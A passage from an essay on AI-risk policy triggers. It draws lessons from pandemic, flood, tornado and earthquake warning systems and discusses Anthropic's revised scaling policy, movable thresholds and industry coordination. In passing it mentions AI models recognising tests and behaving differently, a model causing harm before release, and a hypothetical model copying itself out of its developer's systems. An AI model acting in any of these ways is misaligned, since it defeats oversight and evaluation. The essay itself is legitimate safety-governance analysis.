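| Austin's four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages set to protect hospital beds overall | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
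| Based on Harvard reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The intermediate stages removed most of the lockdown but raised the risk by one percentage point. The French-style trigger, which relied on a late signpost, did worse than Austin's on both measures, with nearly three times as many days in the strictest stage and 14 times the risk. If two weeks' warning is needed, a trigger at 60% of capacity is early enough only when the number of patients takes at least 19 days to double. By the time it fires, the wave is also larger and takes longer to bring down. Planners can't make up for a late signpost by accepting more false alarms of the same kind.

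Austin's system faced its first wave within weeks. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* estimates that by 6 June each infected person was infecting 1.7 others on average. On 15 June the city required masks and limited the size of gatherings.

Winter was a harder test. In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers worked out lower triggers, but the city didn't announce them until admissions began to rise, because it feared losing public trust. It entered the strictest stage on 23 December. The number of intensive-care patients peaked 20 days later, on 12 January 2021, at just below 200.

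So the trigger was early enough, but only just. Yang and colleagues also report that the county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, compared with 161 across Texas. That comparison is weaker evidence, since Austin differs from the rest of Texas in many ways and the system's designers were assessing their own work. AI companies should study the October revision most closely, because a trigger is only as good as the estimate of the hazard level behind it, and Austin's estimate fell by 40% in a few months.

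### Two opposite mistakes at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has to warn nearly every country at once. Within five years, critics accused it first of exaggerating a threat and then of warning too late.

In 2009 WHO ranked new influenza viruses on a six-phase scale. A virus reached the top phase when it was spreading through communities in more than one region of the world, regardless of how ill it made people. WHO declared the top phase for H1N1 swine flu on 11 June, which activated contracts that several governments had signed to buy vaccine. The illness turned out to be mild for most patients, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. An independent review later found no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but it criticised the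 phases for leaving out severity.

The virus did exactly what the top phase described, so it is odd to call this a false alarm. The mistake was to tie an expensive response to a measure of spread alone, when governments cared about both spread and severity. A compute threshold for AI has the same weakness if it leads straight to expensive duties.

Five years later, WHO was slow to respond to Ebola. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, and in June the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency only on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. A panel that WHO commissioned called the delay unjustifiable.

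Part of the problem was that WHO had only one level of alarm. A declaration can lead to travel bans and lost trade for the countries that report an outbreak, so officials had reason to wait until they were sure. The panel suggested an intermediate level that would bring in help earlier without a full emergency declaration.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect on 19 September 2025 let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest alert level. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the conditions include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems. This addresses the 2009 complaint, because spread alone is no longer enough. It does little about the 2014 delay, because WHO would have needed a lower level to act sooner on Ebola.

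The way the amendments became law is also relevant to an international AI trigger. They bind every member state that did not reject them or enter a reservation by 19 July 2025, including those that did nothing (South Centre, 2025). A treaty, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it. The weakness is that a country can still opt out. The United States did, although *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) credits it with starting the process.

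During the pandemic, WHO also assigned countries weekly COVID-19 alert levels. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* compares these levels with hospital figures. In most of the countries examined, the alert came before the peak in hospital patients. But Luxembourg joined the watchlist only when its hospital numbers had nearly peaked, and alert levels for Cyprus and Finland fell while patient numbers were still rising. The rank correlation between alert levels and hospital patients was a mediocre 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Publishing this result let outsiders see the system's weaknesses.

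### Flood aid with a trigger for each action

Aid agencies have usually raised money after a flood. In north-eastern Uganda, the Red Cross instead set up a fund that pays out on a forecast, so it had to decide in advance which forecast was good enough to act on. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that starts with the actions and then looks for forecasts to suit them. The local team estimated how long each action would take and how long its benefits would last.

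| Action | Days to complete | Days of protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out water containers, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 | 30 |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 | 90 |
| Bag food and move it to high ground | 7 | 30 |

The time an action takes determines how far ahead the forecast must come. Moving food needs a forecast a week ahead, while digging trenches needs one four days ahead. These times assume that staff have already bought supplies and trained volunteers at the start of the flood season. How long the action stays useful determines what counts as a false alarm. If a forecaster predicts a flood for Tuesday and it comes on Sunday, the forecast was wrong, but chlorine tablets that last a month are just as useful.

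The team then asked disaster managers how often they would accept acting in vain. It settled on about half the time for all three actions. It dropped evacuation because about a quarter of the managers wouldn't accept a single unnecessary one. By the cost-loss rule, someone who acts only when the chance of disaster reaches 50% believes that the action costs about half of what it would save, which seems high for soap and tablets. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that people often say 50% when they mean that they don't know, so the team may have set its trigger too high.

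The researchers defined a flood as a flow that the river exceeds only 5% of the time, a threshold they chose by comparing river levels in a global forecasting model with disaster records and newspaper reports. The model runs 51 slightly different forecasts a day, and the share that exceed this flow gives the probability of a flood. The researchers then counted how many alarms would have been false between 2009 and 2014.

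That count met the standard of one half, but it covered only six years. When the researchers resampled the data 10,000 times, a trigger at a 50% probability still had a 19% chance of producing more false alarms than the managers would accept. The chance was 18% with a 70% trigger and 24% with a 30% trigger. The record was too short to distinguish well between the three triggers.

The Red Cross went ahead anyway, and in November 2015 a forecast triggered the fund for the first time. Volunteers handed out tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags, and one of the project areas then reported flooding. A single success is weak evidence of how the trigger will perform in the long run, but starting was still reasonable because the actions were cheap and the alternative was to wait years for better data. For such cases, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest checking whether a trigger would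 still be worthwhile under every plausible estimate of the action's costs and losses.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

False alarms may also do harm later, if people hear so many that they stop responding. US tornado warnings are the best place to look for this "cry wolf" effect. About three-quarters of those issued in 2008 were false, meaning nobody confirmed a tornado in the area and period the warning covered.

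Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the country with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas). They estimated that the harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit from longer warnings, so forecasters couldn't save lives by trading one for the other.

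Earlier tornado warnings aren't always better. In one study, deaths and injuries fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times there were more deaths than with no warning. One explanation is that people who see no tornado after 15 minutes decide the warning was false and leave shelter. Cases with long lead times may also be unusual in other ways, so 15 minutes may not be an exact threshold.

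Surveys that ask people how they respond to tornado warnings have given mixed results. In one, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they did not perceive their local warnings as less accurate. It is hard to see how false alarms could deter people who hadn't noticed them, unless they picked up the reluctance from neighbours or habit. Surveys in the southeastern United States found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took shelter, and respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. People also disagree about what a false alarm is, and some would consider a warning correct if the tornado missed them by a few miles.

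The casualty data seem to be the stronger evidence because they record what happened, not what people say they would do. But places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there. It is reasonable to expect some cry-wolf effect and to count it among the harms of a false alarm, but not to treat it as a reason to avoid early warnings. After all, the radar network that forecasters installed in the 1990s raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths fell by 45%.

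### Why an earthquake warning can't be both early and certain

Earthquake warnings work because a phone alert travels faster than the shaking. Instruments near where the earthquake starts detect it, and a computer estimates how hard the ground will shake farther away. But a large earthquake begins like a small one. It grows as the break spreads along the fault, and its first seconds don't show where the break will stop.

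In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning is possible with perfect instruments and computers. In one example, a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and runs south towards San Francisco. The length of the warning depends on how much shaking a user must expect before acting, measured as a percentage of gravitational acceleration.

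| Expected shaking that sets off the alert | Time since the earthquake began | Magnitude so far | Warning in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (light) | About 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% | About 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | About 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% (very strong) | About 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

This is close to the best case, because the earthquake starts far away and spreads toward the city. Someone who needs three seconds to get under a table could use the eight-second warning, allowing another two seconds for the system to detect the earthquake and send the alert. A train driver who needs longer would have to accept an alert at a lower level, even though most earthquakes of that size stop growing before they do any damage.

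In *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019) found that shaking varies so much from place to place that correct alerts wouldn't be the most common result even if the system knew the earthquake's size and location exactly. The best policy overall was to send alerts at shaking levels well below those that cause damage, which produces the fewest misses but many false alerts. This works for actions that do little harm when the alert is false. In the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake early warning new study examines safety potentials and limits*, Men-Andrin Meier, one of the researchers, gives the examples of slowing trains, putting down saws and chemicals, and stepping back from warehouse shelves. Users who lose a lot from each unnecessary stop may get little from the system.

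People seem to mind a false alert more when nothing happened at all. On 4 December 2025 the USGS's ShakeAlert system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded the alert as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. Robert de Groot, the system's operations lead, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert the system had delivered. Within a week, members of Congress wrote to the USGS to ask about the error and the criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary technical account that the agency published on 13 January, traced the error to a combination of faults. AI companies rarely explain a mistaken safety decision so fully or so soon.

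### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Graded alerts carry over well to AI policy, provided that each grade triggers its own action. The middle stages of Austin's COVID-19 alert system helped because each one slowed the virus and made the next stage less likely. An AI company could tighten access to a model's weights at the first grade, limit internal use at the second and pause training at the third. Adding a grade without an action, or only at the top, wouldn't give anyone more time to respond.

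The Ugandan method also applies to AI. AI companies tend to attach a package of safeguards to one threshold, although some safeguards take weeks to put in place and others take years. The table gives each response its own trigger. It uses the buffer formula with the earlier 160-hour hazard and a four-month doubling time, and leaves out the corrections for testing and measurement.

| Response | Time it takes | Highest safe trigger | If the alarm is false |
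|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen existing safeguards | 27 days | 137 hours | Easy to undo |
| Build a new set of safeguards | 3 to 20 months | 95 hours to 5 hours | Partly reusable |
| Protect weights from the most capable states | 2 to 5 years | 2½ hours to 18 seconds | Expensive to abandon |

The 18-second figure is another reason to start on the strongest security without waiting for a sign. The other two rows show the problem with using one trigger for everything. A company that set its trigger at 95 hours would start a slow build too late, and one that set it at five hours would tighten its existing filters about a year and a half earlier than necessary.

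It also helps to consider an action's lifetime, meaning how long it keeps protecting people. If a hazard arrives a year late, a filter that the company keeps updating will still work, whereas a one-off review is out of date as soon as the next model is finished. A planner who expects a hazard "some time in the next two years" should therefore prefer responses that last for two years.

The easiest habit to copy would be publishing how accurate past warnings were. A company could record each trigger that fired, what it expected to follow and by when, and whether that happened. The list would be short, so testers could add forecasts of ordinary test results, which they can check every few months. AISI, for example, wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range. One error could be bad luck, but a record of 20 or 30 forecasts would show whether testers usually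 underestimate models.

As with the bank rules, the ability to learn a good trigger from experience doesn't carry over to AI. If a company has raised three alarms and one was false, the true share of false alarms could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Even with six years of daily river data, the Ugandan team couldn't tell a good trigger from a slightly worse one. Austin's researchers could set a trigger with five weeks of data only because epidemiologists already knew how infections spread and could simulate the rest. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI ability turns into harm, so a company can't simulate 300 futures and count the disasters.

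Disaster warnings also come from public agencies that lose little by issuing them, whereas an AI company may lose sales when its own trigger fires. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a river doesn't do when someone measures it. Both differences are reasons to have somebody outside the company check whether the trigger has been met.

The cry-wolf evidence is harder to apply to AI. A family that shelters from a tornado knows within the hour whether it came. With AI, it can take years to find out whether an alarm was false. In the case of the 2025 biology safeguards, even a randomised trial was too small to settle that question. Until then, people will judge the alarm by whether anything visibly went wrong. An early trigger that works may therefore look like a false alarm, because the safeguards prevented the harm that would have shown it was justified.

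## Is it better to trigger earlier or to respond faster?

Under the buffer formula T = H × 2^(−L/d), a planner whose safeguards would arrive too late can either lower the trigger or shorten the response until the existing trigger is early enough. In the running example of a 160-hour hazard, a six-month response and an 89-day doubling time, the highest safe trigger is 39 hours. With a three-month response, it would be 79 hours.

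Waiting longer also means fewer false alarms, because progress has fewer chances to stall between the trigger and the hazard. Suppose that at each doubling there is a one-in-ten chance that progress stalls for years. (This figure is an assumption, for the sake of the arithmetic.)

| Response time | Highest safe trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Trigger if the response takes half as long | Chance of a false alarm then |
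|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 days | 130 hours | 3% | 144 hours | 2% |
| 6 months | 39 hours | 19% | 79 hours | 10% |
| 3 years | 2 minutes | 73% | 2¼ hours | 48% |

Halving the response time halves the number of doublings the buffer has to allow for, so the 5,000-fold buffer for a three-year response shrinks to about 70-fold. Responding faster helps most when the response is slow, and hardly at all when it already takes only a few weeks.

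The gain is smaller if the company tests rarely. With a test every three months, halving a six-month response cuts the total delay only from nine months to six, which raises the trigger from 19 hours to 39. Responding faster mostly means doing some of the work before the trigger fires, which is itself a form of early action, though a less burdensome one.

### Ways to respond faster

Some of the slowest work on a safeguard is organisational, and a company can do it before it knows exactly what it will need. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of its scaling policy, describes the work that the biology filters required. Staff had to fit the filters into the systems that serve the model, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers who were wrongly blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to run them too. These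 jobs fell to departments with different managers and priorities. A company that has done all this once can probably add a filter for another hazard much sooner.

Security work carries over less easily. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights took effort away from ordinary security, which helps against many threats. For the harder weight protections, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants government agencies to agree on guidelines now and build a prototype in a government facility.

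Granting legal powers in advance removes lawmaking, the slowest step, from the response. The Bank of England could cut its capital buffer in a day in March 2020 because it already had the power. China has a standing system that officials could extend to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's Emergency Response Law already assigns duties for preparing, monitoring, responding and recovering. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But China's specific measures for preventing an AI catastrophe are still underdeveloped.

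The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation, though some versions of the order would need Congress. A standing power can also be misused. The group points out that a government could use a rule based on judgments of risk against a company it disliked, which is harder with a computing limit that applies to everyone. A narrow power that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce that danger.

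Rehearsing a response makes it faster to decide what to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that in a crisis, companies and officials would be having the critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to write guidelines for a sudden surge in AI abilities, and thinks their main value would be making people plan for "the day after". The AI Futures Project proposes choosing outside auditors now and deciding what they may see. It also proposes piloting a rule that companies spend 5–20% of their computing power on safety research that they publish.

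The last way to save time is to start with a step that is easy to undo. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves into a "checkpoint". Reaching it now prompts more tests and faster preparation, whereas before it would have required stronger safeguards. For governments, the AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers. Officials could order the pause without first judging whether any model is safe, and could lift it just as easily. It would not stop all progress, since companies could stockpile training data beforehand and engineers would go on making models cheaper to run.

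### Four views on when to act

People who disagree about early action often want to change different terms of the formula. Slowing frontier AI progress lengthens the doubling time, which has the same effect as shortening the response, because only the ratio L/d matters. Making society harder to hurt raises the hazard level. If that level doubled to 320 hours, the trigger for a six-month response would rise from 39 hours to 77, nearly as much as if the response time were halved. But the trigger for a three-year response would rise only from two minutes to four.

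Amodei and the AI Futures Project want to brake early. The AI Futures Project is confident that hard braking should start by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median dates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think braking today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. Their best argument against waiting is that the response may never come. The government could change its mind, or people could still be arguing about whether companies had reached the milestone while models passed more dangerous ones. Braking gently now would set a precedent and teach officials how to do it.

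The obvious objection to slowing down is that China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that racing ahead with weak security may let Chinese spies steal the strongest models. These are good reasons to use a slowdown to improve security, but weaker support for a long slowdown by one country, which the group accepts could gain a year or so at most.

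IFP would prepare now to slow automated AI research, but slow it only if the evidence called for it. Under its plan, experts would specify which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power from that research to safety work or to products for customers. Most of IFP's 23 recommendations, such as better government testing and stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease, would be worth carrying out even if the danger never came. IFP also fears that without a plan, a frightened public would demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

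This seems the best value for money while the evidence is unclear, but it leaves a slow step in the response because IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider acting. IFP also uses a doubling time of about seven months. If the doubling time is 89 days, officials would have less than half as long to decide.

Sarma and colleagues want security policy to respond to abilities that AI models have demonstrated. They argue that a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Tying policy to demonstrations avoids acting on forecasts, which have often been wrong. They also worry about acting too soon, because premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to measure.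 They note that anyone can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

If the demonstrated ability is the dangerous one, though, the trigger leaves no lead time. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by telling security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and to build testing capacity in advance. They concede that if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s, there may be little time to gather evidence before the biggest decisions. Their approach therefore depends on having safeguards ready before the demonstration.

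Others expect harm to arrive much more slowly than new abilities. Sarma and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the point that a new ability helps attackers only if they can overcome real-world barriers to using it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects will take decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would put resilience first, and think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience has an advantage over every trigger because it works whichever developer's model causes the trouble, can't be set off by mistake, and needs no forecast.

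Slow adoption is less reassuring about attackers, who don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to change how they work. It also doesn't protect against a model that does harm before release, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face.

### The pause that Anthropic gave up

All four views assume that somebody acts when the trigger fires, but the best-known promise to do so is no longer in force. Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that contains no such general promise.

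Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its biology tests could no longer rule out the danger, but couldn't confirm it either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the results came in. Anthropic could act on such evidence itself, as it did with the biology filters in 2025, but the evidence was too weak to persuade rivals and governments to do the same. Meanwhile, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

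The earlier a trigger fires, the weaker the evidence behind it and the less likely competitors are to join in. This is a serious problem for early triggers in general, and Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince the world. He expects a company that paused alone in this "grey zone" to look as though it were raising a false alarm.

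Anthropic also doubted that it could build the later safeguards alone. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing protection against state-backed attackers within two years. He saw no plausible way to have it by then without a pause, possibly of years, or something close to one. In other words, the response time was longer than the lead time. A pause would have given Anthropic enough time, but it dropped the requirement instead.

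Anthropic feared that if careful companies stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The February policy still calls for Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that passes its speed threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The first situation is unlikely while the leading American companies are so close together, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have the information to tell whether either situation applies.

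Critics objected most to losing the mechanism. thezvi complains that the new policy requires nothing before a release, that Anthropic no longer has to stay physically able to pause, and that a company can always convince itself with its own safety argument. He also reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a similar view and softened it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy also had an escape clause, which the second version broadened so that Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. They think the pledge gave the company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because the admission would be so damaging. On balance they prefer honesty about these limits to a promise that Anthropic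 would not keep. But they doubt that a published report of unacceptable risk would influence anyone as much as a pause would, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding Anthropic's new reports.

Williams and Freund seem right that a pledge nobody would honour is worth little, but it is less clear that every company would have broken this one. In the autumn, with no pledge in force and competitors still racing, Anthropic delayed training its next model for at least six weeks until its safeguards were better. A company can evidently pause briefly on its own, but nobody has tested a pause that lasts years.

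### Thresholds that move and developers who stay below them

The February rewrite also removed an earlier threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that once a model reached it, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that the new policy keeps only the higher threshold, for a dramatic speed-up in research, and turns the explanation into a recommendation for the whole industry.

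Not every such change is bad. Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise based on a poor guess about the future can push a company to satisfy the letter of a rule with effort that would do more good elsewhere. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse, particularly if a company moves the threshold just as a model approaches it. Mengesha adds that false alarms create pressure to relax standards. One remedy would be to make a company wait six months before loosening a threshold, which would let it correct mistakes but keep it from moving a threshold out of the way of a model about to cross it.

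A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. If a training run is due to exceed a legal compute threshold by 10%, the company can trim the run to fit. With the industry's training compute growing fivefold a year, that sets the company back about three weeks. Few companies would accept months of extra duties to avoid a three-week delay. Developers gain less from stopping short when duties grow gradually, as in the sloping part of the bank buffer.

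Thresholds that depend on a company's own judgment are even easier to stay below. The February policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable and its leaders judge that the published report omits important information. Anthropic has let METR do a review even though the policy didn't require it.

### Getting companies to act together

Anthropic calls its difficulty a collective action problem, in which every company would be safer if all slowed down, but any company that slows down alone loses out. Karnofsky, though, says he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. Mengesha finds the same pattern in emergency preparation, where everyone shares the benefit but a few companies bear the cost. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, because publishing a trigger leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

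Uncertainty about the hazard level makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When they don't know where the dangerous threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Each player holds back because they expect the others to. AI developers are in much the same position.

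Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and use drills and real incidents to improve the scenarios. Organizations with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act on its own trigger.

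Nobody has built such a registry, and a bond would work only if it were larger than the profit from ignoring the trigger. But filing plans in advance could solve a problem with conditional promises. If two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, neither will start. They could instead each promise to pause on a given date, provided the other has filed the same promise. Each would need to see the other's promise beforehand and check afterwards that it was kept. IFP wants the government and industry to develop technology for checking this, including a data centre whose activity outsiders can verify.

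Some of the groundwork exists. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and that a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings below its red lines. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their own models will pass it. If several developers published these estimates, each could see whether the others expected to need the same safeguards at the same time.

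### What evidence would decide between the positions?

Most of this disagreement is about quantities that people could measure.

| What to measure | Favours early brakes | Favours preparing and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, including unreleased models | It keeps shrinking | It settles after a one-off jump |
| Time from an alarm in a drill to working measures | Many months | Days or weeks |
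| Time from the first demonstration of an ability to serious misuse | Shorter than the response | Years |
| Time Chinese developers would need to catch up if American ones slowed | A year or more | A few months |

The doubling time matters most, and the public evidence on it conflicts. IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while METR's November assessment, which included unreleased models, pointed to a doubling at Anthropic. More automation of research wouldn't settle the matter by itself because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, companies may need it just to keep up the present pace. They think the best evidence is in internal records, such as logs of who or what wrote each piece of code, and suggest that companies share them with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium.

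Evidence on misuse would be the best test of the case for resilience. If criminals still make little use of AI's new hacking abilities a year or two after open-weight models acquire them, slow diffusion protects people better than its critics think. A wave of attacks within months would suggest that resilience can't replace triggers, but by then people would already be suffering the harm.

If other leading developers delay their own training runs while Anthropic waits until January, the case against a company pausing alone becomes weaker. If they use the time to catch up, companies that want to slow down will need a law or an agreement.

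Drills are the quickest of these to run. An evaluator could tell a company that its best model had crossed a threshold, then time how long the staff took to restrict access, stop the relevant training and show that both measures worked. No company has published such a result, so planners have to infer response times from real emergencies. A drill that took three months would be embarrassing, but the company would learn which step to shorten before it had to respond to a real trigger.
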